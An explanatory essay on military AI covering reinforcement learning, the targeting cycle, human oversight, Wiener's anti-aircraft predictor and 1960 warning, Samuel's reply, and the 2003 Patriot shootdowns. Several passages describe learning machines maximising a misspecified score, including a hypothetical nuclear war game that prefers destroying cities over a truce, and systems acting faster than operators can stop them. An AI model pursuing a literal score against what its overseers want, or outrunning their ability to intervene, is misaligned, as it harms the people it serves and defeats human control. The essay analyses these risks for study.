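# Military uses of adaptive game-playing and targeting AI, and their risks

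## How machines predict, play games and choose targets

Military artificial intelligence is a loose name for programs that help armed forces find, understand and fight an opponent. Gun crews in the 1940s had machines that calculated where to aim at a moving aircraft, and commanders have used computerised decision aids since the 1970s. Engineers once wrote every rule by hand, but many of these programs now learn from data, and armies rely on them during wars. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that watches over the law of armed conflict. Its *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes AI decision aids as fully integrated into today's conflicts, above all in planning attacks, choosing targets and judging the results.

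"AI" refers to very different machines, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sound criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Three jobs in particular need to be distinguished: predicting, playing games and choosing targets.

One task is predicting where a moving target will be when a shot arrives. If a shell needs ten seconds to reach an aircraft flying at 150 metres a second, the gunner has to aim 1,500 metres ahead of it. The device or program that estimates the target's future position is called the predictor. It is part of fire control, which is the work of detecting and tracking a target, computing the aim point and directing the weapon at it. If the pilot turns during the ten seconds, the shell misses, and the crew can see that it missed.

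Playing a game is harder than predicting because the opponent responds to each move. The value of a chess move depends on the reply, and the same is true of a turn in a dogfight or a plan for crossing a river.

Identifying targets is a classification task. A program compares a vehicle, building or person with a pattern and returns a label or a score. A long truck under a net may be a missile launcher or a milk tanker, and predicting its speed will not show which. Labeling errors may also never be discovered, even after a strike on the wrong house.

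### Learning from examples and learning from play

Developers usually train target-recognition programs on a great many images labelled with the right answers. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and ask whether so little footage is enough for a weapon that kills people. The comparison is slightly unfair, since 800,000 well-chosen stills can hold far more variety than nine hours of film. But the total alone does not show how many kinds of vehicle, weather and disguise the images covered.

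In reinforcement learning, a program learns without being given the correct answers. It repeatedly acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to get the highest total score. A simple game illustrates the process. Two players start with four counters and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The *state* is the number of counters left when a player's turn comes. The *action* is to take one or two counters. The *reward* is +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers. The *policy* is the rule the program is meant to learn for choosing an action in each state.

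At the start the program moves at random. For every state and action it keeps an estimate of how well that move turns out, beginning at zero, and after each game it corrects the estimates of the moves it made:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

A win raises a new estimate from 0 to 0.1, and a second win raises it to 0.19. After many random games, the estimate stays near +0.5 for taking one counter from four and near 0 for taking two, so the program begins to choose taking one more often.

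The program plays against a copy of itself, which is called *self-play*, so its opponent improves as it does. Both copies soon learn to take both counters when two remain. From then on, a player who takes two from four always loses, because the opponent takes the last two. Taking one always wins, because the opponent faces three counters and must leave one or two. Without being told to leave three, the program has reached the game's equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can gain by changing alone.

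The program learns to maximize the score it receives, regardless of what the designer intended. If a designer wants quick games and rewards both players for finishing quickly, the program will learn to take two from four. The other side then takes the last two, so the program loses in the shortest possible game.

Larger problems need far more play, which computers can supply. Helsing, a German defence company, says its air-combat program Centaur can accumulate decades of simulated combat experience in 24 hours.

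Once a program plays well, its developers can either freeze it or let it keep learning in use. Freezing stops the learning, so the program that goes into service is the one the testers examined. In the counter game, a tester can check a frozen policy completely because there are only four possible piles. If the program keeps learning, someone could tamper with the scoring so that wins count as losses. The program would then learn to lose, and the earlier test results would no longer apply to it.

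Testing before use therefore covers only systems that are frozen before deployment. Tampering is a realistic worry in war, and the ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists it among the ways opponents may make AI fail. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts weapons whose functioning can change after activation among those that may be indiscriminate by nature, a category the law forbids. A frozen program doesn't adapt when conditions change, such as when the enemy repaints its trucks, so developers retrain it, and each new version needs testing again.

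### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise attacks as a series of steps. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published military doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and judging its effect. The phases overlap, and later ones lead back to earlier ones. When there is time, staff officers develop and check a target, put it on a ranked list and send the list to the commander for approval.

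Some targets, such as a mobile missile launcher, are found too late to be included in planned strikes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) sets out six steps for these targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

In the *find* step, a sensor detects something that might be a launcher. Software can search more drone and satellite pictures than any team of analysts could view. In the *fix* step, other sensors turn towards the object to confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for an attack. Software can merge radar, images and intercepted signals into one picture. In the *track* step, sensors keep the launcher in view. If they lose it when it drives into a tunnel, a program can estimate where it will come out, but the staff may have to return to the fix step or even the find step.

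Most of the judgement happens in the *target* step. Officers decide what effect they want and which weapon should produce it. They assess the likely harm to civilians and check the strike against the law of war, the list of places forces must not strike, and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). Then they obtain approval. The Air Force warns that the target step can be the longest. Software can match weapons to targets, estimate damage and rank the options.

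In the *engage* step, the staff confirm that the launcher is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. Software can steer the weapon, and in some weapons it can also select the target and fire. In the *assess* step, sensors observe the target again, and a program can compare pictures from before and after the attack. The staff then decide whether to recommend a second attack.

All six steps may have to fit into a few minutes. The Air Force advises commanders to run them in parallel where they can, but warns that this leaves less time to coordinate and choose the right weapon, and raises the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops. Speed adds another risk when software does the early work. If a program labels the milk tanker a launcher in the first step, the tanker can still be struck even if every later step is carried out correctly.

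### Who starts the attack

A *decision-support system* gives people information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of such systems: describing a situation, predicting what may happen and recommending an action. The ICRC defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that governments and analysts still dispute where the category ends.

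A weapon does not have to be intelligent or new to meet the ICRC's definition. Landmines meet it, and so do the rapid-firing guns that defend warships against missiles, when they run in automatic mode. As the Turkish broadcaster Anews points out, a drone whose pilot chooses the target by remote control does not meet it, however advanced the aircraft. Some products are borderline, such as the Ukrainian module that Wood and colleagues describe, which takes over a drone's final approach if jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

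Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the mission phase of the targeting cycle, while decision support can be used throughout it. They also note that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill immediately, whereas someone has to act on a decision-support system's mistake before it causes harm. That person is the main safeguard, and perhaps one reason decision support has had much less scrutiny than autonomous weapons, a gap Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*.

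A system has a *human in the loop* if a person must start or approve each attack. It has a *human on the loop* if the machine can start an attack while a person watches and can stop it. American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish, makes a similar distinction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it contrasts present systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with future ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring".

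An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, argues for dropping the "loop" vocabulary because it suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack, since nobody supervises a shell in flight. The objection is fair, and it shifts attention to what a person knew and considered before the weapon was fired. But the terms are still useful for the narrower purpose of recording who has to act before an attack can begin.

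### What the law asks, and how approval becomes a formality

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets three rules that matter most for targeting.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they are surrendering or badly wounded, so a person's status can change in seconds.

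*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. If a launcher stands beside an apartment block, somebody has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of destroying it, and the law gives no formula for doing so. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on computer models may displace this kind of judgement.

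*Precautions in attack* require commanders to do what is feasible to spare civilians: verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that reduce harm, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they expected.

The ICRC said in a 2025 submission to the United Nations that these legal duties fall on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself. People using an autonomous weapon must weigh in advance every strike it might make while it is active, whereas those using decision support can weigh each strike individually if they have time.

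An invented example shows how a targeting program can reduce the time for human review. An officer reviews proposed targets on an eight-hour shift. When analysts prepare the proposals by hand, she receives 12 a day and has 40 minutes for each. She can open the original footage, ask who lives next door and send a doubtful case back. Then her headquarters installs a program that produces 240 proposals a day. She now has two minutes for each, enough to read a summary that the same program wrote and press a key. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, she receives 12 bad targets a day. They look just like the other 228, and approving a proposal is usually the correct decision. She is still in the loop, and the log will show a human decision behind every strike.

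*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the problem of time pressure. It can turn the person in charge into what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that this bias, together with the opacity of machine learning, erodes a decision-maker's ability to apply the law. The ICRC shares much of this concern but says decision support may help reduce civilian harm if people design and use it properly. For example, the officer's screen could warn her that a hospital stands two streets from the aim point. She could read the warning in a few seconds, and it would give her a reason to stop.

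## Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor and his warning about war machines that learn

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on prediction during the Second World War. This work was an early and well-documented test of how well a machine can predict an opponent's behaviour from records of past behaviour. He spent his last years warning about machines that learn to play games better by studying such records.

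Wiener volunteered for war research in September 1940, when German air raids on Britain were at their peak, and began working on how to aim heavy anti-aircraft guns. Julian Bigelow, an engineer, joined him that winter. A shell could need 20 seconds or more to reach a high-flying bomber, and the predictors then in use assumed that the bomber would fly straight on. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, a confidential report to the National Defense Research Committee, Wiener (1942) explained why this assumption fails even when the pilot wants to fly straight. Air currents push the aircraft about, the pilot's control is uneven, and the crew on the ground track it imperfectly. If their estimate of its speed is wrong by five yards a second, the aim point is wrong by 100 yards after 20 seconds. The committee's preface adds that if guns became deadly against straight flight, enemy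 pilots would be forced to fly some other way.

### Choosing what to minimise

Wiener first looked for a circuit whose output would run a fixed number of seconds ahead of its input. He tried the idea on a mechanical computer at MIT, using paths made of straight segments. Settings that accurately predicted the straight segments overshot enormously at each change of course, while gentler settings were steadier but hardly predicted at all. The best predictor would have to be a compromise, and to find it he needed a number that measured how bad a forecast was.

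Wiener chose to measure the predictor's error by the mean squared error, which is the average over time of the squared distance between the forecast and the true position. Counting hits would have matched the gunners' goal more directly, but a hit count jumps from one whole number to the next, and the calculus he wanted to use works on quantities that change smoothly.

Wiener acknowledged the faults of this measure. He counted any burst within 40 yards of the aircraft as a hit, and he considered a burst 100 yards away as useless as one a mile away. Suppose that one predictor misses by 30 yards and then by 200, while another misses by 50 and then by 100. Only the first scores a hit, yet its mean squared error is 20,450, compared with 6,250 for the second. Wiener used the measure anyway because he had found no manageable way to treat hits directly.

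### The best forecast from the past

Let *x* be the aircraft's deviation from its average course, for instance its distance to the right in yards, and let *T* be the present moment. The forecast *a* seconds ahead is a weighted sum of all the deviations so far:

forecast of x(T + a) = ∫ k(s) x(T − s) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity

The weight k(s) sets how much the position *s* seconds ago counts in the prediction. Alan Oppenheim, an MIT engineer, told MIT News that Wiener's work was to get those weights right.

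The weights depend on the *autocorrelation*, R(t), which is the average product of two deviations *t* seconds apart, conveniently scaled so that R(0) = 1. If R(10) is close to 1, an aircraft that is now to the right of its course will probably still be there in ten seconds. If R(10) is 0, its present deviation does not help predict its deviation ten seconds ahead.

With the best weights, the error that remains has no correlation with any past position. If it did, some change in the weights would remove part of the error, so the weights would not be the best. To turn this into an equation, multiply the error by the deviation *t* seconds ago and set the average of the product to zero. The average of x(T + a) times x(T − t) is R(t + a), because those two moments lie t + a seconds apart. The average of x(T − s) times x(T − t) is R(t − s). The result is:

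R(t + a) = ∫ k(s) R(t − s) ds for every t ≥ 0, with s again running from 0 to infinity

The engineer measures R from recorded flights and solves for k. The condition t ≥ 0 is there because the predictor can use only positions the aircraft has already passed through.

The equation can be solved by hand when R(t) = exp(−0.05|t|), which means the correlation fades by about 5% a second. If the shell takes ten seconds to arrive, the left side is exp(−0.05(t + 10)), which equals exp(−0.5) × exp(−0.05t), or about 0.61 × R(t). A weight of 0.61 on the present position and zero on every earlier one therefore satisfies the equation. If the aircraft is now 80 yards to the right of its course, the best forecast is that it will be 49 yards to the right when the shell arrives.

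This forecast is still poor. It leaves 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, of the variance unexplained. If deviations are typically 100 yards, errors are typically 80 yards even with the best possible weighting. The unexplained share is only 18% for a shell that takes two seconds, and 86% for one that takes 20 seconds. Better engineering can't reduce it further, because with this autocorrelation the past positions don't contain the missing information.

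Real flights have a more complicated autocorrelation, which spreads the weights over many past positions. The method also needs R to stay much the same from one stretch of flight to the next. Wiener called this a question of fact, and said that any statistical prediction depends on it. An opponent can deliberately change R. For example, a pilot who knows that the guns' predictor averages over the last ten seconds can fly straight for ten seconds and then turn.

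Wiener later described the difficulty in theological terms. The historian Peter Galison explains in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) that Wiener distinguished an Augustinian devil, who cannot change the rules, from a Manichean devil, who bluffs and switches strategy to win. Nature is Augustinian, and autocorrelations suit it well. Enemy pilots can be either kind, depending on how much they know about the guns.

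### What happened on the recorded flights

Bigelow simulated an enemy aircraft in the laboratory. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall while an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. The control set the second spot's speed instead of its position, and a mechanism made the control feel misleading in the hand. The task was deliberately too hard, so the operator wandered around the target in a way that resembled a flight path. A circuit tuned to the operator's earlier runs then predicted the next movements.

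Najafi and Galison report that by the summer of 1942, officials with clearance to see the device found its predictions uncanny, although they reached only a couple of seconds ahead. Galison adds that data from one pilot did not predict another very well. Wiener treated the pilot and the aircraft as a single machine, so the calculation was the same whether a regular sideways rocking came from the pilot's habits or the aircraft's design.

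The committee wanted evidence from real aircraft before it built anything. The Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis in North Carolina gave Wiener the records of two flights, numbers 303 and 304. He took positions one second apart, which turned the integral into a sum of eleven terms, one for the present position and one for each of the ten before it. To separate the aircraft's own movements from the trackers' errors, he used a gap in the data at a period of about 13.5 seconds, and attributed slower swings to the aircraft and faster ones to the trackers.

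Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories devised the simpler rival, the *memory-point* method, which uses a short calculation in place of the statistical study. It draws a straight line from a remembered past position through the present one and extends it. If the remembered position is 10 seconds old and the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, the forecast is three times the present position minus twice the old one.

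On 1 December 1942, Wiener reported how his statistical forecast compared with a straight-line forecast. On flight 303, his was more accurate at 90 of 134 points but produced only 43 hits to the straight line's 41. He had computed his weights from that same flight, which favoured his method. Flight 304 was a fairer test because he reused those weights unchanged, and there the straight line produced 53 hits to his 48. Wiener had chosen his weights to minimise mean squared error, and his forecast still seemed to have a slightly smaller error on flight 304, even though it produced fewer of the hits the gunners needed.

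In January 1943 Wiener tried combining Bode's method, which made the forecast, with statistics from both flights, which corrected its sideways error. The table gives the hits for this combination and for two versions of Bode's method, one with a memory point fixed at the start of the run and one with a memory point always ten seconds back.

| Flight | Bode, fixed memory point | Bode, ten seconds back | Bode with statistical correction |
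|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | 6 | 22 | 23 |
| 304 | 35 | 55 | 49 |

The correction scored 72 hits in total and the moving memory point scored 77, even though the correction's statistics came from the same two flights. Wiener did not explain why flight 303 now produced about half as many hits as in December, so comparisons are safe only within each set of figures. Two flights are also a very small sample, and Wiener thought a proper study would need tens of flights and probably hundreds.

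Wiener considered several reasons for the failure, including bad tracking and the short ten-second record. He was convinced the main one was that an aircraft has ample opportunity to change its pattern during the 20 seconds a shell is in the air. This was true even of these flights, whose pilots were trying to hold a roughly straight course. He judged that deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more could not be usefully predicted, because the path curves too much before the shell arrives.

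An essay in The New York Review of Books says that the project ended because the army could not wait for Wiener and Bigelow's hardware and chose a less sophisticated Bell system that would be ready sooner. That may be true, but Wiener's figures suggest that the army would have gained little by waiting. He told his sponsors that long-range predictors had reached the point of diminishing returns and that the effort should go into faster production and simpler use. He recommended the larger study of flight paths only as a long-term programme, because he expected no great improvement in time for the war.

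The gunners got more help from the proximity fuse, which reached them in 1944 and made a shell explode when it came near an aircraft. The same essay credits the fuse with making the Bell system good enough. MacTutor's *Norbert Wiener and the Science of Cybernetics* traces the mathematics behind Wiener's predictor from an earlier classified report to a book he published in 1949, and names the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov as co-discoverer. Engineers now use the same kind of filtering in radio and vehicle navigation.

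### The argument of 1960

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned Wiener against military research. In January 1947 he announced in *The Atlantic Monthly* that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". In 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, which named his new science of control and communication in animals and machines. By the end of the 1950s, computers could learn to play checkers, and he thought the public had not understood what this meant.

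Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, that machines can surpass their designers. His evidence was the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Wiener was attacking the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it, which is comforting because it implies that a machine's owners can always foresee what it will do and correct it.

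A simple checkers program gives each possible move a score. It adds up features the programmer chose, such as the lead in pieces and the number of available moves, each multiplied by a weight, and plays the move with the highest total. Suppose a piece is worth 10 points and each extra available move is worth 1. A capture that leaves the program with four fewer available moves then scores 6, and a quiet move that gains three scores 3, so the program captures. A learning program searches its past games for the weights that would best have separated wins from losses. If it has often lost when it had few moves available, it may raise the value of an available move to 3 points. The capture now scores −2 and the quiet move 9, so the program plays the quiet move because of a weight that the programmer didn't choose.

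According to Wiener, such a program could beat its author after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. But it played the endgame clumsily because it used one set of weights for the whole game. Chess programs had reached only a fair amateur standard. The claim that machines can exceed their makers was therefore well supported, but only within a narrow game with fixed rules.

Wiener thought that war resembles chess and checkers in that nobody has a complete theory of it. In noughts and crosses, a player can examine every possibility and prepare for a perfect opponent, but good commanders study the opponent they actually have. Admiral Nelson could be bold because he knew his enemies were inexperienced at sea. Planning for the best possible enemy would have led him into a long and indecisive campaign. A machine that learns from past games can also adapt to its actual opponent, but as with a commander's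 experience, it is hard to tell how much of the past still applies. Wiener had met this difficulty in 1942, when statistics from one flight did not apply to the next.

Wiener's argument also concerns speed. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they may do so only after the machine has finished its work. A driver who takes too long to notice a wall will hit it, however good the brakes are. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who cannot stand because the muscles work but send back no information about the position of the legs. Similarly, a stop button is useful to a human on the loop only if that person finds out in time that there is a reason to press it.

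Wiener then discussed the danger in the goal itself, mostly through stories about magic that grants wishes to the letter. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that keeps running until unsold bottles ruin its owner. A learning machine maximizes its score just as literally, and developers of AI fighter pilots have since faced this problem.

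The danger is greater in war, because no designer can train the machine on actual wars. Wiener considered it quite possible that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Fighting enough nuclear wars to train such a machine would probably wipe out humanity before the training was complete, and weapons change so quickly that the lessons would be out of date anyway. The machine would have to learn from a war game whose rules of victory somebody had written.

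That could go wrong if, to take an invented example, the game awarded 100 points for every enemy missile silo destroyed and deducted one point for every city lost at home. An exchange that destroyed 20 silos and lost 30 cities would score 1,970 and a truce would score zero, so the program would learn to prefer the exchange. In Wiener's words, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

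Wiener warned that learning war machines would probably do anything to win a nominal victory if the rules of the game did not match what the country really wanted. Retellings sometimes omit this condition, as Hong (2004) does in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*. Wiener used fables and a factory example, not a study of war games, to explain why he expected a mismatch. Designers could reply that they would play the game many times, notice outcomes such as ruined cities and change the rules. They would catch the faults that their game could reveal, but a danger that nobody had thought to include would stay hidden until a real crisis.

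The danger Wiener described arises when a machine acts too quickly for people to supervise, has a mistaken goal and takes actions that cannot be undone. It depends on this combination because people could stop a slow machine with a bad goal and would not need to stop a fast one whose goal was right. Wiener therefore advised anyone starting such a machine to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

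Wiener's stronger claim, that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, is harder to defend. He compared intelligent machines to the Greek philosophers whom less intelligent Romans kept as slaves, and who, he said, must often have dominated their masters. But a slave has wishes of his own before he receives any orders, and nothing in the checkers example shows that a program does.

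Wiener returned to learning machines in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961) and in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), which ties questions of power and control to the judging of human purposes. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), he wrote that machines may help people, but only by making "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence", and that the future would not be a "comfortable hammock". He told U.S. News & World Report in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger of machines getting the upper hand was real and was essentially one of intellectual laziness. By then he placed much of the blame on people who hand over a decision without working out what they want from it.

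### Samuel's refutation

*Science* published a reply by Samuel, whose own program was Wiener's main piece of evidence, on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone has put in. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. To believe anything else, Samuel argued, is to believe in magic or to hold that the human will is an illusion.

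This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves. If a program has no wishes apart from its instructions, getting better at checkers gives it no motive to rebel.

Samuel's answer is weaker against the claim that machines can surpass their makers, because "put in" can mean two things. Every move of the checkers program follows from its instructions and the games it has played, which Wiener had no need to deny, but this does not mean that the programmer knew the moves in advance. If Samuel could have foreseen them all, the program could not have beaten him. His phrase about subsidiary intentions leaves room for the kind of surprise that Wiener feared, since a program pursuing an approved goal can derive a step that nobody would have approved.

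Wiener's point about speed still holds, because a machine without a will can finish before its operator understands what it is doing. Samuel's position even supports Wiener's point about mistaken goals. The agents in Wiener's fables are dangerous because they carry out requests literally, and a machine that does only what its instructions imply does the same. It will not take into account the cities that the general cared about but left out of the scoring rule.

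Samuel had not changed his mind when he commented on one of Wiener's older papers (Samuel, 1981). He described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the machine's dangers did not come from any independent will but merely embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He complained that people who followed Wiener's later views were blaming the computer for human failings.

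Samuel was right that responsibility stays with people, as it does under the law of armed conflict. But people are also at fault if they write a scoring rule that ignores harm to cities, and a machine that follows that rule is no safer because it lacks a will of its own. In 1981 Samuel cited the computer's large contribution to human progress as evidence. That weakens the case for a general fear of automation, but it is little evidence about the risks of putting a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons, which no country is known to have done by then.

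## The Patriot missile's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track a target, classify it and fire at it without waiting for an order. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, so unlike Samuel's checkers program, it does not learn. But it is fast enough to raise Wiener's worry that a machine may finish its work before its operators understand what it is doing. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft.

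A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters.

### How the system classifies a track

The radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and the computer works out its speed, height and direction, producing a record called a track. The software compares each track with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. The crew see the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

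Suppose, as an invented example, that the software labels a track an anti-radiation missile if the object is flying faster than 200 metres a second, losing height, heading towards the radar and not answering an identification signal. A missile diving at the battery meets all four conditions, but so does a jet with a broken transponder descending to a runway behind the battery. Raising the speed limit to 500 metres a second would exclude the jet, but also any missile flying slower than that. The engineers have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a real attack.

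The identification signal is part of a system called *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The battery sends a coded question, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because transponders can fail. If 1,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile pass a battery, and 2% of the transponders fail (invented figures again), 20 of the 21 objects that don't reply are friendly.

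John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes that crews can choose between. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop".

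### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the aircraft's flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile when the pilot began his descent. The battery's crew, who had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both crew members instantly.

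The inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, when they could have used the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Tornado's IFF had passed a test on the ground, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew did not know about the fault, so they could not follow the air force's procedure for aircraft without working IFF.

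The battery could query the encrypted code, Mode 4, but did not have the codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Checking Mode 1 might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure might have disabled that signal too. The inquiry concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The Patriot crew had few other ways to check the track. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. In principle they could have asked whether a friendly aircraft was due at the base, or waited to see if the track changed. But if the track had been a real missile, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting.

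Accounts differ on whether the crew or the system fired. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but according to slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), both shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode. If the British account is right, the software mislabeled the aircraft and people decided to fire.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

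On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home had listed American Patriots among his top concerns. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the setting or forgot it in the rush.

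The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker picked up White's aircraft instead.

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article preserved in the AI Incident Database. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that Central Command's summary did not explain why the batteries made this mistake.

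The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A working IFF reply might have saved White if the system misclassified his aircraft, but if Hawley is right about the false track, no aircraft was at that position to reply. Hawley's account explains more, and he led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, but the physical cause remains uncertain. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that investigators often had too little data to establish exactly what failed.

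The headquarters staff had very little time. According to the MIT slides, an Iraqi Al Samoud missile's flight lasted three to four minutes, and detecting and classifying it would use up some of that. The staff could still have checked which mode the batteries were in, or aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that the director had enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's finding hindsight bias. The reprimand seems harsh, since the standby arrangement had turned an ordinary order to prepare into an order to fire.

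### Rare errors and many encounters

The Defense Science Board offered a statistical explanation for the deaths. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights over or near about 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very small chance of error in each one could lead to a shootdown.

If *N* is the number of encounters and *p* is the chance of a fatal error in each, then:

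expected number of fatal errors = N × p

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N, if the encounters are independent

In an invented example, a system has two million encounters and a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error in each. The expected number of fatal errors is two, and the chance of at least one is 86%. Yet a test of 10,000 encounters would have a 99% chance of showing no errors. Even if errors were ten times rarer, the chance of at least one fatal error in the two million encounters would be 18%.

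Real encounters are not independent, because an aircraft with a dead transponder cannot answer any radar it passes. Errors therefore cluster around a few flights, which changes the chance of at least one accident but not the expected number. Commanders can lower the expected number by reducing either *p* or *N*. The board recommended doing both, by repairing the IFF system and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft.

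By this argument, a system that rarely makes mistakes can still kill people. But these particular deaths may have been avoidable, because the British inquiry found several faults that people could have corrected beforehand.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about 0.005%. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate at 18% of engagements, because the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The second figure is more useful to a crew, who need to know how often a missile warning is true. The board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If software identified every missile correctly but mislabelled one friendly flight in 4,000, half of its missile warnings would be false.

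### What the crews learned to trust

The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises covered generic threats, with too little emphasis on false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. A Patriot platoon leader quoted in Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026) complained that unrealistically crowded exercises taught crews to "just react".

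Automation bias is usually a habit that people fall into. Here the Army had taught it.

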